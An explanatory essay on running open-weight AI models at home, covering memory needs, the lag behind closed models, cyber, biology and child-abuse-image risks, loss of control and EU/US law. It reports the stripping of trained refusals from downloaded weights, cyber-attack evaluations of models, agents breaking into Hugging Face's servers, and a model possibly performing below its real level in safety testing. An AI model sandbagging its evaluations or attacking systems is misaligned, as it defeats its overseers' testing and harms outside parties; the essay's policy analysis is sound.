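# Open-weight AI models at home: what a government could do about the risks, and what it would mean for civil liberties

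## What is an open-weight model, and who runs one at home?

An open-weight model is an artificial-intelligence model that anyone can download because its developer has published its weights, the numbers that make it work. A language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, converts text to numbers, combines them with the weights through many layers of multiplications and additions, and produces a probability for each word or fragment of a word (a "token") that could come next. Training adjusts the weights until those probabilities are good, and for the leading models it takes far more computing power than anyone has at home. The trained weights are stored as a file, and anyone who has the file and a computer with enough memory can run the model. A model's size is usually given as its number of weights, also called parameters, so a 30-billion-parameter model has 30 billion weights.

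With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights. A user of ChatGPT or Claude sends text over the internet to computers that the company runs or rents, and the model's answer is sent back. Because those computers process every request, the company can log or filter requests and close users' accounts. It can also retire the model. Some developers offer both closed and open-weight models. Google keeps its Gemini models closed but publishes the weights of a smaller family, Gemma. OpenAI's main models are closed, but it released two open-weight models in August 2025. Many of the strongest open-weight models of 2026 come from Chinese firms, including Z.ai (GLM), Moonshot (Kimi) and Alibaba (Qwen).

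"Open-weight" is a weaker term than "open source", which in its strict sense also requires releasing the training data and code. The difference matters little to someone at home, since the weights alone are enough to run and change a model.

### From download to offline use

A home user typically starts at Hugging Face, the main public repository for models, and downloads a file of between a few gigabytes and a few dozen. The file is often a compressed copy that a volunteer has made from the developer's original. The user then needs a program to run it. *Beyond the Cloud* (2025), a study of local models for translators, describes Ollama as a platform for running and customising models on one's own computer, and Llamafile, a Mozilla project, as a single file that holds a whole chatbot and works on six operating systems. The program copies the weights into memory, preferably the fast memory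 on a graphics card. When the user types a question, the program computes one token at a time, adding each to the text before computing the next, until the answer is complete. None of this needs a network connection once the file and the program have been downloaded.

Once someone runs a model on their own computer, the developer can no longer see how it is used. Any record of the prompts, if one exists, is on the user's disk. The developer has no account to close and no server-side filter to apply, and the user can alter the weights to remove the refusals trained into them. The operator of a closed model who discovers a dangerous ability in it can switch the service off the same afternoon. A developer who has published weights can take down the download page, but existing copies keep working. *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) sums up the safety literature by noting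 that open models lack an "undo button". A regulator can therefore no longer rely on the developer to monitor use, refuse requests or withdraw the model.

### How much memory a model needs

What decides whether a given model runs at home is mostly memory, and the sum is short:

memory in gigabytes ≈ parameters in billions × bits per weight ÷ 8

Dividing by 8 converts bits to bytes. Developers commonly release weights at 16 bits each, so a 30-billion-parameter model takes up 60 GB, more than a gaming graphics card can hold. Home users get round this with quantisation, which means rounding each weight to a value that takes fewer bits to store. At 4 bits per weight, the same model takes up 15 GB.

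| Parameters | Weights at 16 bits | Weights at 4 bits | 32 GB gaming cards needed for the 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 4 GB | 1 |
| 30 billion | 60 GB | 15 GB | 1 |
| 397 billion | 794 GB | about 199 GB | 7 |
| 2 trillion | 4,000 GB | 1,000 GB | 32 |

Real files come close to the formula. Google's Gemma 3 27B takes 54 GB at 16 bits and 14.1 GB at 4 bits, according to Intelligibberish's *Open-Weight LLM Showdown Week 5* (2026), where the sum predicts 54 and 13.5. (A quantised file also stores the scaling factors that map the coarse values back.)

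Running a model takes memory for more than its weights. In August 2025 Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, estimated the total. It allowed 0.54 bytes per weight at 4 bits, about 6.6 GB for the cache that holds a conversation of 8,000 tokens, and another 2 GB for overheads. On those assumptions Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card with 24 GB, can run models of up to about 27 billion parameters, and the 32 GB RTX 5090 can run models of up to about 40 billion. A 30-billion-parameter model therefore fits comfortably on the newer card but slightly exceeds the older one's limit. Models that reason at length before answering can average 20,000 tokens, which increases the cache to about 15 GB. By the same arithmetic, the RTX 5090's limit then falls to roughly 25 billion parameters unless the user compresses the cache as well.

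Users can stretch these limits by keeping part of the model in the computer's ordinary memory, which slows it down, or by quantising below 4 bits, which lowers quality. Developers have also turned to "mixture of experts" designs, which use only a fraction of the weights for each token. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has 35 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion at a time. That makes it fast, but all 35 billion still have to be in memory. CodeSOTA's *Local AI model fit for RTX 3090 24GB* (2026) estimates that they take up 17.5 GB at 4 bits, a figure that covers only the weights and was calculated rather than measured.

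An RTX 5090 cost under $2,500 when Epoch wrote in 2025. At that price, the 32 cards needed for a 2-trillion-parameter model would cost up to $80,000, not including the computers to house them. The largest models no longer fit even on a single professional desk-side workstation, so NVIDIA's *DGX Station* page has a November 2026 guide to running Z.ai's GLM-5.3 across two of the company's workstations.

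### What a home machine can do in late 2026

The hardware limit has moved slowly, but the models that fit within it have improved a lot. Ahmad Osman, a practitioner, described the change in a talk on the website of AI Engineer, a conference series. He said he once ran Llama 2 on an RTX 3090 graphics card and now runs a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same card. He rates the Qwen model above the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3. If he is right, comparable ability now needs about a fifteenth of the memory. He also said that a year earlier no local model worked inside Claude Code, Anthropic's tool that lets a model write and run software.

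Neoteric (2026), a small blog, reports that Qwen3.6-27B scored 77.2% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, against 87.6% for Claude Opus 4.7, both from April 2026. Epoch rated that benchmark "Flawed" in September 2026, so the ten-point gap is weak evidence of what work the two models can do. Still, developers expect people to use models of this size for real tasks. NVIDIA, which sells the cards, describes Muse Glimmer, released by Meta in August 2026, as a 30-billion-parameter model for agents that run on local machines and carry out long sequences of steps, such as setting up a software project or revising documents. The recommended models also change quickly. Between January and July 2026, Classmethod's developer guide (2026) changed its recommendations for general chat, for coding and for users watching their costs.

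### How far open models trail closed ones

The most commonly quoted figure for the lag between open and closed models compares the best of each, regardless of size. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that this lag had averaged four months since January. It measured the lag with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. For each day of the period, Epoch took the highest-scoring open model and found the latest date on which the leading model of the time was not significantly better. Epoch counted the open model as matching the leader if it scored higher in at least 5% of resampled versions of the data. That test is lenient, and when Epoch required the open model to have the higher score outright, the lag rose to six months.

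The gap averaged 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11. Eight points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. As a rough cross-check, Epoch AI's trend line shows the leading models gaining about 14 points a year since September 2024, so 8 points is nearly seven months of progress, which is closer to the strict reading than to the headline figure.

Epoch gives two reasons why the true gap may be larger. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune more aggressively for the public ones, and developers of closed models do not always release their best systems. A LessWrong essay, *How far behind are open models*, compared public and private tests and concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. But it adds that some hosting services run open models badly, which would exaggerate the difference.

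Other estimates vary around these values. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different index and found that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. An October 2026 entry in *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's running list of its work, puts the lag in cyber ability at six to seven months. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) judged in August that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could handle many of the coding and agent tasks that had generated Anthropic's revenue. Four months is probably the low end for the lag, and about half a year is easier to defend.

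Little of this applies to home users, because most of the open models at the top of these rankings do not fit on a gaming card. For models that do fit, Epoch AI found a lag of 6 to 12 months in August 2025: 6.3 months on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a little over 7 on two tests of knowledge and reasoning, and 12.4 on LM Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. Epoch warned that small models are more likely to be tuned for particular benchmarks, so the lag in everyday use may be longer.

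That estimate is more than a year old, but Epoch's later scores allow a rough update. The hosted version of Alibaba's 35-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5, from February 2026, scores 144.9 on Epoch's index. The best closed models reached that level about eleven months earlier, in March 2025, with Gemini 2.5 Pro (144.6). That gap agrees with the older range, but it rests on one open model. The 90% interval for Qwen's score runs from 141 to 151, so the gap could be anything from a few months to well over a year. A copy compressed to 4 bits to fit a home graphics card may also do somewhat worse than the hosted version.

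So someone at home with one good graphics card can probably run roughly what the leading laboratories were selling a year ago. We can only guess whether that lag will hold. In a second piece from AI Engineer (2026), Osman forecast that a model as able as GLM-5.2 would run on a single RTX 5090 by late 2027, and called this forecast conservative.

### Who runs models at home, and why

The best evidence on the people involved comes from r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for running and adapting open models. Lee and colleagues, at the University of Texas at Austin, collected 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments from March 2023 to January 2025. They used software to sort the posts into 56 topics, kept the 23 relevant to their questions, and selected the most-discussed threads from those. One researcher then labelled the material by theme. The paper gives the sample as 134 posts and 2,270 comments in one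 place and as 124 posts and 14,813 comments in another. The larger comment count perhaps covers whole threads, and the smaller one only the comments the researcher labelled.

The themes they counted most often among the motives were these:

- tinkering (284 coded remarks), most of it about building tools
- cost (144)
- privacy (129)

Thirty-four remarks were about censorship, meaning the wish for a model without the safety filters of commercial services, and another 42 were about role-play. The researchers picked the threads these remarks came from for relevance, so the counts show what people talk about but cannot be used to estimate what share of users has each motive.

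Most of the reasons behind the counts are mundane. Members complained that companies changed their models without notice and broke working set-ups. One used a model in therapy and needed patients' words to stay on the machine. Another worked out that processing 8 billion tokens cost $20 in electricity at home, compared with $400 from the cheapest online provider, though someone else calculated that an Apple laptop would have to run at full capacity for six years to pay for itself. Those who wanted uncensored models compared a filtered one to "a dull knife that can't cut", and used uncensored ones for horror stories and erotic role-play.

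What put people off was the difficulty of installing the software, and weaker performance, especially in languages other than English and Chinese.

Lee and colleagues report that members saw little risk of misuse and argued that bad actors will exist with or without the models, but their codebook lists 14 remarks that rate the risk high and 14 that rate it low. The forum's members also do not fully represent home users. Reddit over-represents young men, some members work in the industry, and the data end in January 2025, more than a year before the release of newer home-sized models such as Qwen3.6-27B and Muse Glimmer.

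### What home research consists of

Forum members do a good deal of testing. When one of them measured how much quality a model loses at 8, 6, 5 and 4 bits, others ran the same comparison and added their results. One contributor tested a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on 410 computer-science questions and posted its score of 65% to extend somebody else's table. University researchers use similar models. *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models* (2026) chose the most-downloaded models under 25 billion parameters and ran most of them at 4 bits, though on a data-centre chip. *Leveraging Language Models to Discover Evidence-Based Actions for OSS Sustainability* (2026) excluded any model that needed more than 12 GB of graphics memory, an amount available on a mid-range gaming card.

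Fine-tuning means further training on a small set of examples, and it can also be done on one graphics card. Usually, people freeze the quantised weights and train only a small set of additional ones. One member described fine-tuning a 34-billion-parameter model on an RTX 3090 Ti with 24 GB of memory. Others fine-tuned models for Dutch, medicine and writing database queries. When one member released a fine-tune called WizardVicunaLM but could not afford to train larger versions, several others donated computing time and trained it at 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters.

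Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it computes an answer, requires access to the weights, unlike ordinary testing. Someone with the weights can record the intermediate numbers, change them and see how the output changes, whereas a closed service returns only text. Lee and colleagues cite this access as a reason researchers outside the big laboratories want open models. Few hobbyists seem to do this work, however. The projects in Lee and colleagues' sample fall under headings such as evaluation, quantisation, fine-tuning, datasets and retrieval, and none is labelled interpretability.

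Some people also run agents, programs that let a model act in a loop by reading a file, running a command, looking at the result and deciding on the next step. In the forum's earlier years these were often small conveniences, such as a script that had a local model sort the day's news feed by the owner's interests. By 2026 chipmakers were marketing to the same people. NVIDIA's *From RTX to Spark* promotes Google's Gemma 4 for agents on home machines. It also promotes software that adds security to OpenClaw, an agent program, and lets it use local models. If a local agent goes online, the websites it visits can see its traffic, but the model's developer still sees nothing.

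## What harm could one person with a local model do?

A home user with a capable model could do harm in three ways. They could misuse it deliberately, to break into computers, work towards a biological weapon or make sexual images of children. They could cause an accident in honest research, for instance by running an agent that acts on somebody else's systems. Or they could contribute to a loss of control over advanced AI, where AI systems act against people's wishes and nobody can correct them.

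What matters for policy in each case is the marginal risk: the harm an open-weight model adds beyond what the same person could do with closed models, search engines and books. For deliberate misuse it is roughly a product:

marginal risk ≈ people who try × (chance of success with the model − chance without it) × damage per success

This is a simplification, since a good model might also tempt more people to try, but it helps sort the evidence. Nearly all the published tests concern the middle term, while much of the disagreement is about the other two.

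Anyone who holds a model's weights can remove its safeguards. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper counts about 7,000 models from which somebody has deliberately done so. How much risk these models add depends on how well the safeguards on closed models work. If criminals can get around those safeguards, they can use the strongest closed model, and a weaker open one adds less. As the big companies get better at refusing criminals, the marginal risk of open weights grows, because an open model becomes the best tool available to them.

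### Breaking into computers

Governments have tested AI models for cyber misuse more thoroughly than for any other kind. In July 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compared two leading Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed ones. The institute gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst could do to ones that required ten years' experience in cybersecurity. GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it, and V4-Pro matched one released five months before it.

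The institute also had the models attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. The institute therefore estimates that open models trail by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. It considers the network result weaker evidence than the short-task results because it has fewer simulations of this kind than short tasks.

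Moonshot's Kimi K3 followed later in July. *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a joint test by UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). On the same simulated network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one run out of ten. The two institutes also tested it on 41 known flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Kimi K3 scored 32%, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running arbitrary code on the target, which the best models did for about 20 of the 41 flaws.

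A stronger open-weight model followed within weeks. Z.ai judged GLM-5.3 so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it held back the weights for two weeks before publishing them. Axios reported the delay in August in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, who work for Z.ai's competitor Anthropic, write in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that the model can build complete working exploits without human help, as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could in April. Barry also measured GLM-5.3 for Epoch's estimate of a six-to-seven-month cyber lag, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. That lag probably puts the model level with closed ones from before Mythos Preview. Both findings can be right if GLM-5.3 has the same kind of ability as Mythos Preview at a lower level. The newsletter Interconnects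 AI had forecast that no open-weight model would match Mythos in 2026, and on Barry's estimate that forecast still holds, though narrowly.

None of these tests closely resembles a real attack. The simulated network has no defenders or alarms, and the model starts with access to it. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* adds that GLM-5.2 solved none of the challenges in a suite of long attack scenarios. The model often managed the reconnaissance or an early break-in but then failed to build on that. The tests also have the model work alone, so they don't measure how much further a person gets with its help.

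GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, so at 4 bits its weights need 160 GB. That fills five 32 GB gaming cards and leaves no memory for processing a prompt. Six cards would cost up to $15,000 at Epoch's 2025 price, which is within reach of a determined hobbyist or a small gang but well beyond the usual home set-up. If models that fit on one card trail the frontier in cyber ability by about a year, as they do in general, something like Mythos Preview would run on an ordinary gaming computer around spring 2027. That date is a guess, because UK AISI warns that its figures do not predict whether open models will repeat the latest jumps.

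A model's low cost may matter to a criminal as much as its skill. UK AISI estimates that one long run on its simulated network costs about $85 with Claude Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. At DeepSeek's price, someone can afford to fail many times. Defenders also use open-weight models. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, closed models refused to help Hugging Face's investigators analyze the attack because they mistook the work for an attack. The investigators used open-weight models instead, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. No test described here compares the benefit to criminals with the benefit to defenders.

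### Biological weapons

Biology, unlike cyber, has an experiment on people. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory techniques. Participants were randomly assigned to one of two groups. One group could use the internet without AI, and the other could also use the leading models of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. Over eight weeks of four-hour sessions, participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the making of a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they made carried a gene for a fluorescent protein. They received safety training and a stocked laboratory but no instructions.

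The researchers' main measure, chosen in advance, was whether participants completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%), so there was no sign that AI helped on this measure.

The secondary results, by contrast, lean in favor of AI. With AI, 68.8% of novices succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% without, and they did so about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more of the AI group reached the step. Pooling all the tasks after the fact, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. For the three core tasks together, the estimate is 1.32, with a range of 0.69 to 2.35. Since 6.6% succeeded without AI, that would mean about two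 more successes per hundred novices, though anything from two fewer to nine more would fit the data.

The trial found no significant difference, which makes a very large effect unlikely, but the trial was so small that a moderate effect remains quite possible. The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish. So few people finished in either group that, by the researchers' calculation, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests a modest effect.

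The trial used closed models, but they included Google's Gemini 2.5 series, which a home-sized Qwen model now roughly matches on Epoch AI's general index. That index does not test virology, and some of the trial's other models were stronger, so the trial is more likely to overstate than understate the help a home model would give. Its control group also had no AI, whereas marginal risk is measured against what people can do with closed models that have their safeguards on. Those models still explain plenty of ordinary laboratory work, so the difference a home model makes should be smaller. But Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, because later models and practised users may do better. The trial also left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory, which a lone attacker would have to do too.

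Tests of the newer open models instead measure how often they refuse risky requests. GLM-5.2 blocks fewer sensitive biological questions than American models, according to CAISI (2026). The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the dual-use biology or offensive cyber tasks in a test by the non-profit SaferAI. A home user can remove the refusals anyway, so these results matter mainly for people who wouldn't take the trouble to remove them.

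### Sexual images of children

Open-weight models' lag behind closed models hardly matters for sexual images of children. Image models small enough to run on a gaming graphics card have existed for years, and because the output is itself the illegal material, the offender doesn't need a laboratory or access to anyone's network. Working at home also avoids hosted services, which could refuse the request and report the account.

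The kind of marginal risk is therefore easy to see, and the middle term of the formula is close to its maximum. An offender could find existing images without AI, but a local model can make new ones in any quantity, including of a particular child whose ordinary photographs the offender has. The harm also builds up case by case rather than in one catastrophe, so arguments about pandemics or collapsing networks fit it poorly, whichever side they support.

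### Accidents in honest research

The Hugging Face break-in is the clearest example of an agent harming outsiders without anyone intending it, and it involved a large company's own agents. An honest person can have the same accident with a closed model, which limits how much open weights add to the risk of such accidents. However, a local model has no provider who might notice and cut the agent off.

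An accident at home would probably start with an ordinary mistake, such as network settings that leave a practice target connected to the internet. UK AISI and CAISI conclude from Kimi K3's one complete run that it can attack small, poorly defended company systems by itself when someone directs it to and gives it a way in. A researcher testing that ability would direct it to. The models that fit on one graphics card are weaker, and the larger open ones often lose track of what they are doing during a long attack. However, an agent can do damage without finishing a 32-step attack, since it can delete files on a shared drive in one step. A home user also runs only one or a few agents, far fewer than a company might, so an accident would probably be small and mainly harm the user and the people around them.

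A less obvious way to contribute to harm is to publish a modified model. Someone may remove a model's refusals in order to write horror stories or study how refusals work, then upload the result for others. If a stranger misuses it, the harm depends on what the first person shared, even though nothing went wrong on that person's own machine.

### Loss of control

One home user probably adds least to the risk of AI systems acting against people's wishes, so long as the large companies stay ahead. The most capable models run in the companies' data centres, so if models are going to act this way, those copies will be able to do so first and with far more computing power. Scott Alexander makes a related point in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* (August 2026). When OpenAI was founded, he and others feared that anyone with an open model could become a leading laboratory, but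 a person who downloads a model can use it and lacks the computing power to improve it much.

Alexander also relies on the lag. He argues that if companies learn to make their own models safe but the open ones are dangerous, the safe models will have about six months to warn people and prepare. That figure matches the stricter of Epoch AI's two counts. An older post, *Some thoughts on open-source AI*, argues that a rogue open model would gain little power by copying itself across the internet, and that AI inside influential institutions is the greater worry. But its author was comfortable with a lag of a year or two, and the lag is now shorter than that.

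The harder case is when a developer misses a model's dangerous ability in testing, perhaps because the model performed below its real level, and then publishes the weights. Thousands of people would be running the model by the time anyone discovered the ability. Each of them would add almost nothing to the risk, which would come mainly from the developer's decision to release the weights.

### How much can anyone conclude from this?

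Known incidents are a poor guide to what people do with local models. Anthropic found that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, and it banned and reported the accounts. As CBS News points out, it could do this because Claude runs on a service it oversees. If those people had used a model at home, nobody else would have seen their questions. Known cases will therefore overrepresent closed models.

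People who oppose restrictions have some grounds for calling the evidence of marginal risk thin. The one sizeable trial in biology was inconclusive, and in cyber there are many tests of models but few of people. In July 2024 the US government's telecommunications agency, quoted in *Open Source Safety*, recommended monitoring the risks without immediately restricting open weights, but that advice predates every model discussed here. Thin evidence of harm also doesn't show that the models are safe, and *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, a September 2026 paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, notes that both developers and government institutes now treat an AI-enabled terrorist attack as a credible concern. Calling the concern credible doesn't establish how likely an attack is, though, and both estimates below of how bad things could get involve a good deal of guesswork.

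### A hundred thousand deaths a year, and a case for accepting them

Greenblatt (2025), in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, considers open models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. He guesses that releasing such models would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation, compared with a world where only well-guarded closed models had that ability. This figure averages many years with few or no such deaths and a few years with very many. Most of it comes from an added chance, "somewhat more than 0.1%" a year, of a pandemic like COVID-19, which he takes to have killed around 30 million people.

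Those numbers are only roughly consistent. A 0.1% chance of 30 million deaths is 30,000 expected deaths, so reaching 100,000 takes a chance of about a third of a percent, or a worse pandemic. Greenblatt says the estimate is very uncertain and depends on the number of at least slightly competent bioterrorists, which nobody knows. In June 2025, he also thought it plausible that some models had already crossed the threshold, and put the chance that OpenAI's o3 had done so at perhaps 35%. The wet-lab trial included o3 and found at most a modest benefit, which should lower that probability somewhat.

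Despite the death toll, Greenblatt concludes that people worried mainly about AI takeover should not campaign against such releases. Open weights let researchers outside the companies study how models work, and they show the public what AI can do. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%, and expects about 20% of people to die from takeover and other causes. With risks that large, a very small reduction is enough to offset the deaths. With 8 billion people alive, 100,000 deaths equal a change of about 0.001 percentage points in the chance that everyone dies.

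The weak point of the argument is that the same sum works in reverse. If open weights raised the risk of takeover by a thousandth of a percentage point, say by spreading techniques that speed up AI development, the conclusion would flip. Greenblatt acknowledges this possibility and thinks the benefits probably outweigh it, but it is very hard to know whether so small an effect raises or lowers the risk. Readers also objected that safety researchers had mostly used small open models and barely touched the largest. If they are right, most of the research benefit comes from models that fit on home machines, which reach any dangerous level later than the largest ones. Greenblatt does not go as far as recommending release. He wants developers to keep virology data out of training and to support the screening of DNA orders, and he thinks open weights probably become a bad idea once models can greatly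 speed up AI research or copy themselves and survive unaided.

### Would there be a warning?

Alexander reaches a similar position on political grounds. He argues that the public hates paying to prevent a disaster and readily overreacts after one, so advocates should press for early action only where waiting for the first shock would be too late. He includes AI takeover because a clever adversary would hide until it was ready. Early action against hacking is unnecessary, in his view, because criminals will do billions of dollars' worth of damage first and governments will step in long before the internet collapses.

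He finds bioterrorism scarier but applies the same reasoning. Most bioterrorists are ineffective. The median death toll of the non-state attacks on Wikipedia's list is zero. He argues that AI will make bioterrorists twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective, and that an anthrax letter campaign that kills two people will be enough to set off a ban.

Alexander himself raises the best counterargument, which is that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI progress so fast, that nobody may attempt an attack between the doubling and the thousandfold increase. How likely that is depends on how often people make attempts. As a made-up example, suppose the interval lasts a year and attempts come at random. If they average one every two years, the chance of no attempts in the interval is e^(−0.5), or 61%. If they average three a year, it is 5%. Alexander replies that AI will make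 attempts more frequent as well as deadlier, and that hacking alone will get people's attention anyway.

The first half of that answer is speculative. It also depends on someone noticing the effect, and they might not, because doubling a median of zero deaths still gives zero and an attack planned with a local model leaves no company logs to connect it with AI. The second half is stronger, since hacking is common and the models are already good at it. But their progress in hacking has been uneven. UK AISI counts two closed models from April 2026 among the largest jumps it has seen since it began testing. Among open models, Kimi K3 produced no full exploits on the institutes' benchmark in July, and by the end of September Fasano and colleagues were describing complete ones from GLM-5.3. They used different tests, so the actual improvement may be smaller than it looks.

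A ban passed after the first shock would stop new releases, but the model behind the attack would stay on every disk that held it. Waiting is therefore safe only if society can live with whatever people have already downloaded by then. Alexander's bet succeeds if the first shock is a wave of hacking and open models are still poor at biology at that point. But if the first shock is biological, the ban will come after the dangerous model has been released. His advice is also about where AI safety advocates should use their limited influence, and that reason for waiting does not apply to a government that can easily take a precaution.

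## What does the law require of home users, and who enforces it?

A hobbyist might download Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, fine-tune it on a gaming card to see how easily its refusals can be removed, and post a write-up of the results online. The AI-specific laws of the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom require almost nothing of this hobbyist, because they mostly regulate the companies that build models or sell services based on them. *Local AI Governance* (Sokhansanj, 2025) traces this pattern to an assumption, often unspoken, that AI would run in data centres where a regulator could find it. The hobbyist is still bound by the model's licence and by general laws on crime, data protection and copyright, and a home user is much more likely to break one of these than an AI-specific law.

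### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, assigns duties by role. A provider develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. A hobbyist who has only downloaded a model such as Qwen is at most a deployer, and Article 2(10) exempts individuals from deployers' obligations when they use AI for "a purely personal non-professional activity" (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 2*). The Act's definition of a deployer also excludes such use (SpringLex, 2024).

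Publishing the results makes it harder to call an activity "purely" personal. EU data-protection law has a similar exclusion for personal and household activity. In 2003 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this exclusion did not cover Bodil Lindqvist, a Swedish parish volunteer who had written about her colleagues on a public web page. A court might read the AI Act the same way, but that would make little difference to hobbyists, because most of a deployer's duties concern high-risk uses such as hiring or credit scoring, and most of the rest require telling people when they are dealing with AI or its output. The ruling matters more under data-protection law, where someone who fine-tunes a model on other people's messages and then uploads the model probably takes on the same kind of legal duties as a company that handles personal data.

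The Act excludes hobbyists more clearly than professionals. A university researcher or freelance consultant who ran the same experiment on the same card would be acting professionally and would need one of the Act's two research exclusions. Article 2(6) covers systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research, which doesn't describe Qwen but might describe the modified copy. Article 2(8) covers research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market. But its last sentence (reproduced by DATUREX, a German data-protection firm) removes testing "in real world conditions" from the exclusion, so a researcher who tries out an agent on real customers could lose it. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) argues that the Act's obligations apply in many more cases than AI researchers realise.

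The Act's open-source exemptions mainly help whoever releases a model. Article 2(12) excludes AI systems released under free and open-source licences, unless they are high-risk or fall under the Act's bans or its transparency rules. Article 53(2) separately exempts general-purpose models, and Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024) sets out the conditions. The licence must let people use, change and redistribute the model, and the developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and usage. A developer who qualifies can skip much of the technical documentation but still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. Models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 FLOP, don't get this exemption.

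If the hobbyist uploads the fine-tuned weights as well as the write-up, they could in principle become a provider, because the Act's definition includes private individuals and free releases. In practice the Commission has set the bar far out of reach. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original training. A standard approximation shows how far away that is:

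training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Fine-tuning a 27-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens, about a hundred novels' worth of text, takes roughly 1.6 × 10^18 FLOP. The European Commission counts a model as general-purpose only if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP, so a third of the original model's training compute is always at least 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, about 20,000 times what the fine-tuning takes. A gaming card that sustained 10^14 operations a second, a generous figure, would need more than ten years to do that much computation.

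Not knowing how much computing power Alibaba used makes little difference here. According to the law firm Freshfields, someone who cannot find or estimate the original figure uses a threshold of a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other. Crossing that threshold would bring limited duties in most cases. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* explains that the new provider has to document only the modification, unless the model carries systemic risk, in which case all the duties for that category apply.

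This threshold is based on how much computing power someone uses to modify a model, which is a poor guide to how dangerous the result is. Removing a model's refusals takes far less computing power than teaching it a new language, so the modification that most worries safety researchers is among the least likely to trigger the Act.

### The United States

No federal law requires a private person to register, get a licence or report anything before running or changing a model at home. Some states have passed AI safety laws, but these apply to large developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers "frontier developers", who have used or intend to use more than 10^26 operations to train a model. Its heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

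The hobbyist's gaming card would take about 30,000 years to perform 10^26 operations. A hobbyist who starts from a model that somebody else trained with that much computing power isn't covered either, because SB 53 counts only the computing power that the hobbyist has used. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois' SB 315 are also aimed at the largest developers. Montana, by contrast, has passed a law establishing a "right to compute".

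The federal government also runs a voluntary safety review of new models, about which little is public. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, writes that it "apparently excludes open weight models", partly because of a campaign led by Nvidia and a new trade group, the Little Tech Association. He wants the government to include them, and he considers the review voluntary in name only, since a company that refuses to cooperate risks export controls or some other intervention. That threat works on companies with something to sell. If the review did cover open-weight models, Meta would have more to do before publishing one, but a hobbyist would notice only if a model came out late or not at all.

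Senator Josh Hawley's *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* comes closer to criminalizing hobbyists. Hawley introduced the bill in January 2025, after the Chinese model DeepSeek shook American technology stocks. It would ban the import of AI technology or intellectual property developed or produced in China, starting 180 days after enactment. The bill defines technology to include software and makes no exception for private use. But it doesn't define "importation", so it's unclear whether downloading a file would count. The Commerce Department would presumably have to settle that in the regulations the bill requires within 90 days.

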